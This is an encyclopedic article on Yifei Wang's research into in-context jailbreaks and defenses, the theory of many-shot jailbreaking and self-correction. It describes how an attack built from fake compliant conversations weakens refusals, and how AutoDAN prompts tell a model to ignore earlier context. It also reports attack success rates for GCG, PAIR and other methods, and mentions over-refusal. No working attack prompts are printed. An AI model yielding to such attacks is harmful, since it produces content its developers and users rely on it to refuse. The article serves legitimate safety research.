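# Yifei Wang's research on in-context jailbreaks, defenses and the theory behind them

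## Yifei Wang's career, stated aims and the basic ideas

Yifei Wang is a machine learning researcher who works on the theory of how AI models learn and on how their safeguards fail. He received a PhD in applied mathematics from Peking University in 2023, and that December he became a postdoctoral researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), working with the computer scientist Stefanie Jegelka. He has since joined Amazon's AGI SF Lab, according to *CSRv2* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which notes that he did his work on the paper while still at MIT.

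His most direct contribution to AI safety is a 2023 paper on how a few examples in a prompt can weaken or strengthen a chatbot's refusal of harmful requests. He later led theoretical work on how models correct their own answers. Much of his other research is mathematical work on how models learn from unlabelled data.

DBLP, a computer science bibliography, lists Yifei Wang as *Yifei Wang 0001* to distinguish him from five other researchers with the same name, one of them an electrical engineer at Stanford. Yisen Wang, a co-author on most of his papers, is one of his former doctoral advisers.

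### Basic ideas

A language model is a program that produces a likely next word from the words so far, and it writes whole passages by repeating that step. Developers first train it on a very large body of text. The training program hides the next word, the model predicts it, and the program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, according to how wrong the prediction was. This is self-supervised learning, in which the training targets come from the data itself and no human labels are needed. It also works for images. In contrastive learning, for instance, a program crops one photograph in two ways and trains the model to give both crops similar representations (the lists of numbers by which the model encodes an input) while keeping those of other photographs apart.

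After this first stage, a model will continue almost any text, including harmful text. Developers therefore train it further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and the result is called an aligned language model. "Aligned" describes this training and does not guarantee the model's behaviour. A jailbreak is an input that gets an aligned model to produce what it was trained to refuse. Wei, Wang and Wang (2023), in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, use "jailbreaking" slightly differently, to mean the model's act of answering a malicious prompt, so that they can discuss how likely that act is.

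In-context learning is when a model learns a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Suppose a prompt contains the lines "carrot: vegetable", "salmon: fish" and "cheddar: cheese", and ends with "pear:". A capable model will write "fruit", even though nobody told it to sort foods. Without the examples, it might just as well have written a definition or a recipe.

Each completed line in that prompt is a demonstration, or shot, so the prompt is a 3-shot prompt. In work on jailbreaks, a demonstration is an example request with an answer that shows either compliance or refusal. Wei and colleagues found that a few of these could raise or lower the probability of jailbreaking without fine-tuning, which is further training of the weights.

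Researchers usually measure a jailbreak by its attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that the model answers instead of refusing. The rate depends on which requests are tested and on who or what decides whether a reply counts as an answer, so rates from different papers may not be comparable.

### Education and early work

Wang studied applied mathematics as an undergraduate at Peking University from 2013 to 2017, spent two years there as a master's student in machine perception, and began his doctorate in 2019. He worked in Zhouchen Lin's laboratory, with Jiansheng Yang and Yisen Wang as co-supervisors. The biography for his later University of Rochester talk, *Principles of Large-Scale Foundation Models*, lists his undergraduate degree as data science and adds a second one in philosophy.

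Yifei Wang won one of his two 2021 prizes, the Best (Student) Machine Learning Paper Award at the European conference ECML PKDD (ECML PKDD, *Awards*, 2021), for work on generative adversarial networks. In these, a generator that makes images is trained against a discriminator, which is trained to tell them from real ones. Users normally discard the discriminator after training, but *Reparameterized Sampling for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Yifei Wang, Yisen Wang and colleagues, 2021) kept it to help select better images, and made each candidate depend on the one before so that fewer were wasted. The same four researchers also published a study of graph neural networks, which model data made up of points joined by links, at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences.

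The other 2021 prize, the Silver Best Paper Award at a workshop on adversarial machine learning at ICML (another of the main conferences), went to a paper closer to safety. Adversarial training means training a model on inputs altered to cause errors, so that it learns to resist them. *Demystifying Adversarial Training via a Unified Probabilistic Framework* (Wang, 2021) described this resistance and the ability to generate images within a single probabilistic model, and used the connection to extend adversarial training to unlabeled data. The connection also led to new ways of generating images, which reached an Inception score of 9.61 (a measure of image quality and variety, where higher is better) on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures. Earlier models of the same family scored lower.

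### Collaborators

Yisen Wang is an assistant professor at Peking University. His university page, *Yisen Wang*, lists his subjects as self-supervised learning theory, trustworthy machine learning and graph learning. The same list would describe Yifei Wang's work almost as well. In February 2026, DBLP listed 43 conference papers for Yifei Wang, 40 of them co-authored with Yisen Wang. The other three date from Yifei Wang's time at MIT and have Jegelka as a co-author.

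Yifei Wang kept working with Yisen Wang's students in Beijing after moving to MIT. The collaboration with Qi Zhang goes back at least to 2022, when they published a theory of contrastive learning at ICLR and a study of masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden parts of an image, at NeurIPS. In 2024 they worked on a variant of contrastive learning called non-negative contrastive learning. In 2025 they published a paper, with Zhang as first author, on whether features that people can interpret also make a model more robust.

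Zeming Wei was an undergraduate when he and Yifei Wang began to publish together. Their first joint paper, at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2023, was about adversarial training that protects some classes of image better than others. The jailbreak paper followed that October, while Wei was a visiting student at Berkeley. Its first version had three authors, and a later version added Ang Li and Yichuan Mo. In 2025, Wei listed it as a preprint with more than 200 citations.

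Yuyang Wu worked with Wei, Jegelka and both Wangs on the self-correction paper, which won a prize at an ICML workshop on in-context learning before it appeared at NeurIPS in 2024. Yifei Wang's biographies call the prize a "Spotlight Award" in one place and a "Best Paper Award" in another. Wei lists it as "Spotlight Award (Best Paper)", so the two names evidently refer to one award. In 2025 Wu was first author, with Yifei Wang second, of a preprint on how long a model's written-out reasoning should be.

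### Wang's case for theory

Wang has said that powerful language models need to serve human purposes and have guardrails against abuse. He aims to find out when existing alignment measures fail under jailbreaks or other attacks. He also wants systematic ways to build models that withstand both attacks and ordinary changes in their input data.

In the abstract of his University of Rochester talk, Wang argues at greater length for approaching this through theory. He attributes the performance of large models such as GPT to two mechanisms. One is self-supervised learning on a massive scale. The other is what he calls test-time learning, which takes place while a model is in use. His main example is the long, reflective reasoning of models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1. Researchers understand both mechanisms poorly, so they rely on a good deal of trial and error. Identifying the underlying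 principles would let them design models more effectively and make the models more reliable.

He then applies this to each mechanism. For self-supervised learning, he proposes a framework based on graph theory, the mathematics of points and links, to describe how well such models generalize to data they did not see in training. He uses it to explain why methods that look very different all learn meaningful representations without labels, and to suggest practical ways to make models more efficient, robust and interpretable. For test-time learning, he offers theory and designs intended to improve capabilities and safety together. He aims for more "principled, interpretable, and trustworthy" models.

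In another, narrower talk, MIT CSAIL's *Contextualizing Self-Supervised Learning*, Wang discussed why recent advances in self-supervised learning had levelled off after great progress, especially on images. Wang named the lack of context as the most critical obstacle. For example, a model that has learned to ignore rotation will ignore it in every task, which helps it recognize a cat at any angle but makes it harder to tell a 6 from a 9. One remedy in the talk is to let the representation adapt to its context, so that the same model can treat rotation as important for one task and irrelevant for another. The other is self-correction, in which a model reflects on its own predictions and each attempt becomes part of the context for the next.

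The Amazon-era paper also moves from diagnosis to design, this time on a problem of efficiency. Search systems store each text or image as an embedding, a list of numbers that is often thousands long, and Guo and colleagues wanted lists with only two or four non-zero numbers. An earlier method, which combined self-supervised contrastive learning with a network that compresses the list, performed badly with so few non-zero numbers. They traced much of the failure to "dead neurons", positions in the list that never become active for any input. Training adjusts only the few positions that are active for a given input, so a position that stops activating for every input is no longer adjusted and stays inactive.

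To fix this, they began training with 64 active positions and steadily reduced the number over the first 70% of the run. They also replaced the self-supervised signal with labelled pairs, such as two photographs of the same class of object, because the model was using its few active positions on noise. When the task required it, they retrained the whole underlying model as well as the layer on top. With two active positions, the share of dead neurons fell from 80% to 20% and accuracy rose by 14%.

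Wang's talk abstracts and professional pages contain no statement on catastrophic risk from AI, on a pause in its development or on regulation.

### The NeurIPS 2024 workshop on red teaming

Wang was also one of eight organizers of *Red Teaming GenAI: What Can We Learn from Adversaries?*, a day-long NeurIPS workshop held on 15 December 2024. Red teaming is the practice of deliberately probing a system for failures before others find them. The other organizers were Valeriia Cherepanova, Bo Li, Niv Cohen, Yisen Wang, Avital Shafran, Nil-Jana Akpinar and James Zou.

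The central question was how to identify risks in new systems before they cause harm in deployment. In their call for papers, the organizers wrote that fixed benchmarks go out of date once developers tailor their models to them. They wanted evaluations to keep up with safety researchers, who were constantly finding new breaches. They also noted that many risks remained despite work on alignment, jailbreak defenses and removing unwanted concepts from models. The harms they had in mind included security vulnerabilities, discriminatory output, privacy breaches and copyright violations.

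Seven people gave invited talks. Danqi Chen spoke on simple failures in generative models and how to fix them. Niloofar Mireshghallah spoke on how models leak private information and copy text without repeating it word for word. Jonas Geiping discussed when adversarial attacks on language models matter, and Max Kaufmann described red teaming of AI systems in government. Andy Zou, Vitaly Shmatikov and Gowthami Somepalli also spoke.

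Three of the six shorter contributed talks dealt directly with jailbreaks. Nathaniel Li and colleagues reported that defenses did not yet hold against people who attack a model over several turns of conversation. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues reported that they had failed to find image jailbreaks that carry over from one vision-language model to another. Valentyn Boreiko and colleagues proposed a more realistic account of what an attacker can do. The other three talks covered automated red teaming, the memorization of training text, and attacks that spread among AI agents. Roei Schuster, Yaron Singer, Alex Tamkin and Bo Li took part in the panel discussion.

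## Changing a model's refusals with a few examples

In a paper released in October 2023, Wei and colleagues introduced the terms "in-context attack" for using examples of compliance to weaken a model's refusals and "in-context defense" for using examples of refusal to strengthen them. They published a journal version in *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence* in 2026.

### How the two techniques work

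In an in-context attack, the attacker writes a prompt that looks like a conversation in which an assistant has already answered harmful requests, and ends it with the request they want answered. The attacker does not need to see the model's weights or search for special strings of characters. The attack exploits the same ability that lets a model sort foods after seeing three examples.

The defense uses that ability to make the model refuse harmful requests. A developer picks one or two harmful requests, writes a refusal to each, and formats each pair as a completed exchange between a user and an assistant. The developer then puts these exchanges at the start of every prompt, before anything from the real user. Wei and colleagues picked their demonstrations at random, so carefully chosen ones might work better.

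The extra text slows the model slightly. In the 2023 tests, generation took less than twice as long as with no defense. It took about four times as long with RAIN, in which a model checks its own drafts, and 10 to 100 times as long with erase-and-check, which deletes parts of a prompt and tests what remains. A model whose prompt is full of refusals may also start to refuse harmless requests, as happened in later work on medical models.

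### The theory: two distributions in one model

In the 2023 version of the paper, Wei and colleagues suggested informally that demonstrations act like a small amount of fine-tuning, and they left a proper theory to future work. They included a theorem in the May 2024 version.

The theorem treats the model as a mixture of two probability distributions over text, a harmful one with weight λ and a safe one with weight 1 − λ. For an aligned model λ is small, so the model usually refuses. Each demonstration is evidence about which distribution the conversation comes from. Compliance with a harmful request is much more probable under the harmful distribution, so demonstrations of compliance increase that distribution's weight, and demonstrations of refusal reduce it.

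Two more quantities are needed. Δ is the minimum strength of the evidence in one demonstration: the answer in a harmful demonstration must be at least e^Δ times as probable under the harmful distribution as under the safe one, and the reverse for a safe demonstration. ε is the margin of error. Suppose a judge scores every answer from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). With enough harmful demonstrations, the model's expected score is no more than ε below that of the purely harmful distribution. The number k that guarantees this is

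k ≥ (1/Δ)(ln 2 + ln 1/λ + ln 1/ε).

With enough safe demonstrations, the expected score is no more than ε above that of the purely safe distribution. The bound is the same except that 1 − λ replaces λ:

k ≥ (1/Δ)(ln 2 + ln 1/(1 − λ) + ln 1/ε).

In the proof, the probability ratios for separate demonstrations multiply, so after k harmful ones the whole prompt is at most e^(−kΔ) times as probable under the safe distribution as under the harmful one. Wei and colleagues show that the gap in expected score is at most 2/λ times this ratio. Setting (2/λ)e^(−kΔ) equal to ε and solving for k gives the first bound, and the second follows by symmetry.

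If Δ = 2, λ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the sum in brackets for harmful demonstrations is 0.69 + 4.61 + 2.30 = 7.60. Half of that is 3.80, so four demonstrations are enough. For safe demonstrations, the sum is 0.69 + 0.01 + 2.30 = 3.00. Half of that is 1.50, so two are enough.

In the first result, a small λ gives limited protection because λ appears inside a logarithm. Making it a hundred times smaller adds only 2.3 to the bound, which raises the number of harmful demonstrations from four to seven. In the second result, a model with λ = 0.01 is already within 0.01 of the safe distribution without any demonstrations, well inside the margin of 0.1, so the two refusals are sufficient but unnecessary when the prompt contains no attack. The theorem does not cover the case a defender cares about most, in which the user's message contains an attack.

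Wei and colleagues did not measure Δ or λ for any real model, so the theorem cannot predict how many demonstrations GPT-4 or Llama would need. It also rests on the strong assumption that, under either distribution, the answer depends only on the latest request. Demonstrations can then only shift the balance between two fixed ways of answering.

Real models do not behave like this. Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, tested four open models on 1,404 harmful requests, with demonstrations as earlier turns of the conversation. In one experiment, every demonstrated answer began with "Answer:". Llama-3.1-8B copied that opening in 86.9% of its refusals, so the demonstrations influenced its answers even when it refused. Gemma 4 31B almost never copied a demonstrated opening when it refused, but often did when it complied.

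The order of the demonstrations also affects how often models comply. It has no effect in the theorem, because a product is the same whatever the order of its factors. Dai and Patel gave the models 32 harmful demonstrations and 32 benign ones, in which an assistant helps with a harmless request. Gemma complied 35 percentage points more often when the harmful ones came last than when they came first. The difference was about 19 points for Llama and 13 for OLMo-3.1-32B.

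The benign demonstrations also test the theory. A harmless request should get a helpful answer under both distributions, so a benign demonstration should be almost no evidence for either one. This held for OLMo. But adding benign demonstrations to a fixed number of harmful ones made Llama and Gemma comply less, and GPT-OSS-20B very slightly more. The mixture reasonably explains why a few examples can have a large effect, but it leaves out much of what models learn from them.

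### Results from 2023 and 2024

Wei and colleagues used two checks to decide whether an attack had succeeded. They searched the reply for stock refusal phrases and had a language model judge it. When the checks disagreed, a person decided.

The May 2024 version reports results for GPT-4, then one of the strongest models available. On AdvBench, a standard set of harmful instructions, 20 demonstrations raised the attack success rate from 0% to 81%.

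The defense results depend heavily on what the attacker knows. Many of the tests used GCG, which uses a model's internal calculations to find a string of characters that makes the model comply when added to a harmful request. In 2023, Wei and colleagues ran two versions of this test. In the first, they made the strings without the defense and then added two refusals to the prompt. In the second, a harder, adaptive test, they made the strings with the refusals already in place.

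| Model and attack | No defense | Two refusals, string made without them | Two refusals, string made with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, a string for each request | 91% | 6% | 61% |
| Vicuna-7B, one string for many requests | 96% | 0% | 68% |
| Llama 2 7B, a string for each request | 32% | 0% | 8% |
| Llama 2 7B, one string for many requests | 88% | 0% | 17% |

The refusals stopped almost all attacks by attackers who did not know about them. They still helped Llama 2 a lot when the attacker did know, but most of those attacks succeeded on Vicuna.

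The 2024 results have the same pattern. With two safe demonstrations, the success rate of attacks transferred to Vicuna from another model fell from 60% to 4%. The success rate of adaptive GCG attacks, averaged over three models, fell only from 65% to 40%. The defense did worse against PAIR, reducing its success rate from 59% to 48%. In PAIR, one language model keeps rewording a request until another answers it. These requests are ordinary sentences, so a defense that works well on strange strings of characters may do little against a persuasive request.

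Wei and colleagues also tested the defense against the attack. Ten harmful demonstrations succeeded against Vicuna 87% of the time, and adding only two safe ones reduced this to 56%. In the 2023 version, they had already warned that the defense might fail against longer attack strings and more search, and said they did not want to encourage "over-optimism about AI safety".

### Many-shot jailbreaking

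*Many-shot jailbreaking* (Anthropic, April 2024) described an attack that uses up to 256 demonstrations. Wang wrote that month that it "simply extends" his group's attack from 5 demonstrations to 256.

In Anthropic's full paper, *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) describe their method as a scaled-up version of few-shot jailbreaking, which they say Rao and colleagues had proposed and Wei and colleagues had studied. They also credit Wei and colleagues with finding that demonstrations can work even when they do not match the final request.

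Length made more difference than "simply" suggests. On several tasks with Claude 2.0, five demonstrations never worked, while 256 worked consistently. Anil and colleagues argue that ordinary safety training can handle the short version of the attack but fails against the long one, so a defender has to treat them differently. Wei and colleagues' theorem and 20-shot results are in the May 2024 version of their paper, dated a month after Anthropic's announcement.

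Anil and colleagues also measured how the effect grows with the number of demonstrations, n. They averaged the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives a harmful answer, which falls as that answer becomes more likely. This average followed a power law, Cn^(−α) + K, where α sets how quickly the model learns from the examples. Harmless tasks followed the same kind of curve, which suggests that the attack uses the model's general ability to learn from a prompt. If so, it will be hard to prevent the attack without damaging that ability. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family needed fewer demonstrations.

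This growth differs from that in the theorem, where each demonstration adds at least Δ to the evidence however many came before it. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) kept the idea that a model updates its beliefs but let the evidence grow as a power of the number of examples. Their curves fitted Llama-3.1-8B well. If that power were one half, for instance, an attacker would need four times as many demonstrations to get twice the evidence. That would help explain why models that accept very long prompts are so much more exposed.

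The subject of the demonstrations also mattered. When Anil and colleagues asked for deceptive content after demonstrations about discrimination only, the attack failed. Demonstrations from every category except deception worked about as well as demonstrations of deception. A mixture of one harmful and one safe distribution does not obviously explain this, because compliance on any harmful subject should shift the model toward the harmful distribution.

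Training against the attack only increased the number of demonstrations it needed. Anil and colleagues trained models to give harmless replies to prompts with up to ten harmful demonstrations. The models became less likely to give a harmful answer when the prompt contained no demonstrations, but adding demonstrations raised the probability about as fast as before. In the theorem's terms, training seems to have reduced λ without changing Δ.

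They then tested the in-context defense against a prompt with 205 harmful demonstrations. Adding refusals at the start cut the attack's success rate only from 61% to 54%, while a plain warning against being jailbroken, placed before and after the prompt, cut it to 2%. The comparison was not quite even, because the refusals were at the very beginning, with the whole attack between them and the final request, while part of the warning came at the end. If refusals lose force with distance, as Dai and Patel found that harmful demonstrations do, the beginning was a bad place for them, although the standard method puts them there.

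### Later tests of the defense

The Peking University group has itself reported that a fixed set of refusals does not carry over well to new attacks. *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval* (2025) first tests an attack called Skeleton Key, which succeeded 53.4% of the time on average against three undefended models. Defenses with fixed demonstrations often failed against it. A few new demonstrations suited to the attack reduced its success rate, so the group proposed retrieving suitable examples for each prompt and adding more as new attacks appear. This is a sensible improvement, but someone still has to notice a new attack before anyone can write a demonstration for it.

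Yanshu Wang, Shuaishuai Yang and colleagues (2026), a separate team at Peking University, studied how demonstrations combine with a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* compares a role-based prompt, which tells the model that it is a safe and harmless assistant, with a task-based prompt, which tells it that its task is to give safe answers. The team added three demonstrations to each prompt, either refusals or ordinary questions and answers, and tried six kinds of jailbreak.

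Their main finding is that demonstrations help role-based prompts and harm task-based ones. The largest gain and the largest drop both came from Qwen-7B-Chat on AdvBench. Adding refusals to the role-based prompt raised the share of safe answers by 4.5 points, from 94.6% to 99.1%. Adding ordinary questions and answers to the task-based prompt lowered it by 21.2 points, from 96.5% to 75.3%. Adding refusals to the task-based prompt also lowered it, by 13.6 points.

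The evidence that demonstrations reduce safety is stronger than the evidence that they improve it. Averaged over all four datasets, they slightly lowered safety even with role-based prompts, by 0.6 points for ordinary examples and 0.9 for refusals, though results varied widely between models. Demonstrations made Qwen3-8B less safe with either prompt in its reasoning mode, in which it works through a problem before answering. Adding refusals to the role-based prompt lowered its share of safe answers from 90.8% to 77.6%.

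Yanshu Wang and colleagues explain the difference by attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs the parts of its input. They say demonstrations reinforce a role but draw attention away from a task, though they did not inspect the models' attention to check this. They argue partly that a role description benefits from coming first in the prompt. But they define both kinds of instruction as coming first, followed by the demonstrations and then the user's request, so position alone cannot explain the difference.

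The effect of the instructions without any examples is more striking. Under attack on AdvBench, the role-based prompt alone raised Qwen3-8B's share of safe answers from 75.6% to 98.8%. Together with Anthropic's result for the warning text, this suggests that a developer should try a clear instruction first, and add demonstrations only if tests on that model show a benefit. The study covered small models, mostly with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

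Demonstrations did better in a more specialized setting. *Enhancing the Safety of Medical Vision-Language Models by Synthetic Demonstrations* (Xue, Abbasi-Asl and Pedarsani, 2026) studied models that read medical images and answer questions about them. A user might ask such a model how to use a scan for insurance fraud. Model-written demonstrations made the models safer against text and image jailbreaks across nine types of medical imaging, without a large loss of performance.

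The difficulty was over-refusal, in which a model refuses legitimate clinical questions. More demonstrations reduced it. Where there was room for only a few, Xue and colleagues proposed mixing examples of harmless questions being answered with examples of harmful ones being refused. They caution that real clinical questions may be more ambiguous than their test questions, which were short and clear.

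Dai and Patel's tests with mixed demonstrations also provide the best evidence on newer models. With up to 128 demonstrations, Llama, OLMo and Gemma 4 complied more often as the share of harmful ones rose, so the attack still works on some models released in 2026. GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI released in 2025, stayed robust throughout. Dai and Patel suspect that OpenAI trained it specifically to withstand long runs of harmful examples.

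Dai and Patel could look at the effect of training more directly in OLMo, because its developers publish the model at several stages. After training on example answers alone, the model complied with harmful requests more often as the number of benign demonstrations grew, as if it had learned to be generally agreeable. The effect disappeared after preference optimization, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. In Llama and Gemma, benign demonstrations reduced harmful compliance, so Dai and Patel suggest that examples of ordinary helpfulness might be used as a defense instead of examples of refusal.

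## How a model can improve its own answers

Self-correction, unlike in-context defense, doesn't depend on someone writing good answers in advance. The model answers a question, a critic judges the answer, and the model answers again with its first attempt and the judgement in the prompt. The critic can be a person, a program that runs code the model wrote, or the model itself. In *A Theoretical Understanding of Self-Correction through In-context Alignment*, Yifei Wang, Yuyang Wu and colleagues (2024) developed a mathematical account of how this could work inside a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They then ran tests on small artificial tasks and on two chatbots.

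### The setup

Examples in self-correction differ from ordinary demonstrations in that they come with scores and may contain poor answers. Developers already use such data in preference optimization, which changes the model's weights. Wang, Wu and colleagues use the term "in-context alignment" for the version that leaves the weights unchanged.

Language is too complicated for a proof, so the theory uses numbers instead. The question is a list of numbers, x, scaled to length 1. The right answer is W\*x, where W\* is a matrix (a table of numbers) that the model isn't given. The prompt contains several answers to x, each with a score, and a good critic gives higher scores to answers nearer the right one. The model has to use the scores to improve its prediction, Wx.

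### Two answers

Suppose there are two answers, and y₁ has a higher score than y₂. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, turns their distances from the prediction into a probability that y₁ is the better one:

P = exp(−‖Wx − y₁‖²) / [exp(−‖Wx − y₁‖²) + exp(−‖Wx − y₂‖²)].

The loss, which the model should make as small as possible, is −ln P:

L = ‖Wx − y₁‖² + ln[exp(−‖Wx − y₁‖²) + exp(−‖Wx − y₂‖²)].

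It falls as the prediction gets closer to y₁ relative to y₂. Gradient descent reduces a loss by repeatedly taking a small step in the direction in which it falls fastest. Write β₁ for P, β₂ for 1 − P and η for the step size. One step then moves the prediction by

2η[y₁ − (β₁y₁ + β₂y₂)].

This equals 2ηβ₂(y₁ − y₂), so the prediction always moves in the direction from the worse answer to the better one. It moves farther when it starts closer to the worse answer.

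For example, let the prediction be 0, the preferred answer 1, the other answer −1 and the step size 0.1. Both answers are equally far from the prediction, so β₁ and β₂ are both 0.5 and the weighted average in the round brackets is 0. The prediction moves by 2 × 0.1 × (1 − 0), to 0.2, and P rises from 0.5 to 0.69. β₂ is now 0.31, so a second step would be smaller and would take the prediction to about 0.32.

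A transformer can do this with two attention heads. Each head takes a weighted average of the items in the prompt, using a function called softmax to turn raw numbers into positive weights that add up to 1. The first head puts its weight on the answer with the highest score, so it returns y₁. The second head weights each answer by its closeness to the current prediction and returns β₁y₁ + β₂y₂. The layer multiplies the first result by −2η and the second by 2η, then adds both to every answer.

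This shifts the answers instead of the prediction, but the effect on the loss is the same. In the example, the heads return 1 and 0, so the two answers move from 1 and −1 to 0.8 and −1.2. The shifted answers are as far from a prediction of 0 as the original answers are from a prediction of 0.2.

The layer cannot detect a wrong score. If the critic had given −1 the better score, the same calculation would have moved the prediction to −0.2.

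### Ranking more answers

Wang, Wu and colleagues use the Plackett-Luce model for N answers, which extends the Bradley-Terry model to a full ranking. It treats the ranking as a series of choices, first the best of all N answers, then the best of the remaining N − 1, and so on. There is no choice to make when only one answer is left, so the gradient has N − 1 terms.

An attention head can easily pick out the highest score but not the fifth highest, so the construction works down the ranking. The first transformer block finds the top answer and adds the first term of the gradient. Its feed-forward network, the part that processes each item separately, then masks that answer so that the next block finds the runner-up. Each block has three heads and handles one term, so this construction needs 19 blocks for 20 answers, though a shallower one may exist.

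The theorem proves that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them or that any real chatbot corrects itself this way. The main proof also leaves out causal masking, the rule that each word can draw only on itself and earlier words, although an appendix covers an extension. Masking matters in practice because it gives the earliest positions more influence as the number of layers grows, as Xinyi Wu, Yifei Wang and colleagues proved in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025).

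### Tests on artificial tasks

Wang, Wu and colleagues trained a 20-layer version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, from scratch on tasks like the one in the theorem to see what it would learn. Each prompt had up to 20 answers. They made each answer by mixing the correct answer with a random one, and scored it by the correct answer's share of the mix.

The trained transformer's error fell quickly as the prompt grew. Ordinary gradient descent on the same data did better with few answers, but the transformer did slightly better with about 14. The error rose as the team replaced more of the scores with random numbers.

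They then changed one part of the network at a time. A 5-layer model did much worse than a 20-layer one, though adding layers beyond 15 helped little. Models without softmax or without feed-forward networks could hardly do the task. Models with one attention head did badly, while those with three, four or six did about equally well, which is consistent with the three heads in the theorem.

The experiments match the theory well but not exactly. The construction needs 19 blocks to rank 20 answers, yet trained models with 15 layers did almost as well as those with 20, so they may use a shortcut or a different method. Varying the number of heads also changed the model's size, because each head had a fixed width of 32. The one-head network was a third as wide as the three-head one, which could explain some of its poor results.

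### Tests on chatbots

Wang, Wu and colleagues applied a simple procedure to real language models that they call Checking-as-Context. The model answers a question, reviews its answer when prompted, and then answers the question again. The user sees only the last answer.

They first tried self-checking on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes. One question describes a grandson and grandfather trying to book a cab by phone, and asks which one was uncomfortable using the phone. The correct choice is "unknown", unless the question adds a detail that settles it. Self-checking improved the results of Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B in most categories of bias. The exception was physical appearance, where it made Llama 2's results slightly worse. On Vicuna, the gains were larger in categories where the model judged its own answers more accurately, as the theory predicts.

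They also tested it against jailbreaks, using 100 harmful requests from AdvBench. The attacks were two forms of GCG, plus AutoDAN, which searches for long, readable prompts that bypass a model's safety training. The table shows attack success rates. "Reminder" is a short instruction to be safe.

| Model and attack | No defense | Reminder | In-context defense | Check, then repeat the request | Check, then ask for a better answer |
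|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, GCG string for each request | 95% | 94% | 4% | 2% | 1% |
| Vicuna, transferred GCG string | 90% | 59% | 17% | 0% | 0% |
| Vicuna, AutoDAN | 91% | 88% | 86% | 88% | 29% |
| Llama 2, GCG string for each request | 38% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 2, transferred GCG string | 41% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 2, AutoDAN | 12% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On Llama 2, a reminder worked just as well as self-checking, so the results do not show that self-checking in particular helps. On Vicuna, the improvement against AutoDAN came from changing the procedure. AutoDAN prompts can tell the model to ignore everything that came before, so repeating the request after the check can make the model ignore the check. Wang, Wu and colleagues therefore asked the model to refine its earlier answer, which reduced the attack's success rate from 88% to 29%.

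The reported tests of self-checking include no adaptive attacks, which were much more successful than other attacks against in-context defense. Self-checking might resist them better than in-context defense did, but an attacker could try to manipulate the check as well as the answer.

Three rounds of checking with the basic method also made Vicuna 7.7 times slower. A faster variant stores three harmful requests in advance, with the model's answers and checks, and puts them in every prompt. It took 1.3 times as long as no defense and did about as well as the basic method against GCG, but AutoDAN still succeeded 80% of the time. Because the stored answers are mostly refusals, this variant is close to in-context defense with a check added to each example.

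### What the critic has to get right

In further tests on BBQ, the team gave Vicuna correct judgements of its answers and then replaced a growing share with wrong ones. Performance fell almost linearly as that share grew, and the gain eventually disappeared. Written judgements helped more than verdicts alone, and a written explanation followed by a verdict helped most.

A Qwen model with 1.8 billion parameters failed to improve its answers even when given correct judgements of them. One possible reason, according to the theory, is that comparing several answers requires network depth. A model this small may also be bad at following the instruction to revise.

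Extra rounds helped only when the judgements were reliable. Vicuna benefited from up to three rounds when the judgements were correct. When it judged its own answers, they got worse after about one round, because each mistaken judgement stayed in the prompt and influenced the next attempt.

This helps explain an apparent conflict with earlier work. In 2023, Jie Huang and colleagues published *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. Wang, Wu and colleagues summarize it as finding that models did not really improve their reasoning without outside help, such as being told whether an answer was correct. They explain the difference by saying that models recognize harm more easily than mistakes in reasoning. Huang and colleagues' result also applies to the models of 2023, and developers have since trained models to reason at length and revise as they go. Wang, Wu and colleagues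 describe self-correction as pivotal to OpenAI's o1.

The claim that harm is easy to recognize needs more support. Wang, Wu and colleagues report that self-checks in the jailbreak tests were close to 100% accurate. But without a defense, more than 90% of Vicuna's answers to these attacks were harmful, so a model that called every answer harmful would also have scored above 90%. The default check was a leading question, which asked the model whether its answer wasn't harmful or improper. In three printed examples, the model agreed that a refusal was harmful or improper, so it seems to have been judging the request instead of the answer. A neutral question gave similar results, so the wording may matter less than the small share of harmless answers in the test.

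In a later study, *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification*, Yi Zhang, Yuxin Chen and colleagues (2026) had three open reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters judge a mixture of safe and unsafe answers. They scored the judgements with F1, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. Random guessing scored 60 to 64, while the smallest model scored 48 and the other two about 71. After training on examples of safe answers, all three models gave safer answers themselves but scored below random guessing at recognizing unsafe ones.

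Yi Zhang and colleagues then trained the models only to judge. Each model wrote answers, a stronger model wrote a critique and a verdict for each answer, and the smaller model learned to reproduce those critiques and verdicts. The models' F1 scores rose to between 86 and 89. The models also gave safer answers, although no one had trained them to do so. On WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised harmful requests, the attack success rate against the largest model fell from 44.4% to 6.8%.

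Most of the improvement came from the critiques. When the largest model learned from verdicts alone, attacks from another collection, Fortress, succeeded 46.8% of the time, compared with 19.2% for the full method and 52.6% with no safety training. H-CoT, an attack that plants reasoning in favour of compliance, still worked at least 90% of the time on all three models. Further training with rewards for safe answers reduced this to between 38% and 64%.

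This method changes the weights, so it is not in-context alignment. It suggests that developers should test a model's judgement before using the model as a critic, and that they can greatly improve that judgement with about 6,000 examples.

### Unfamiliar tasks

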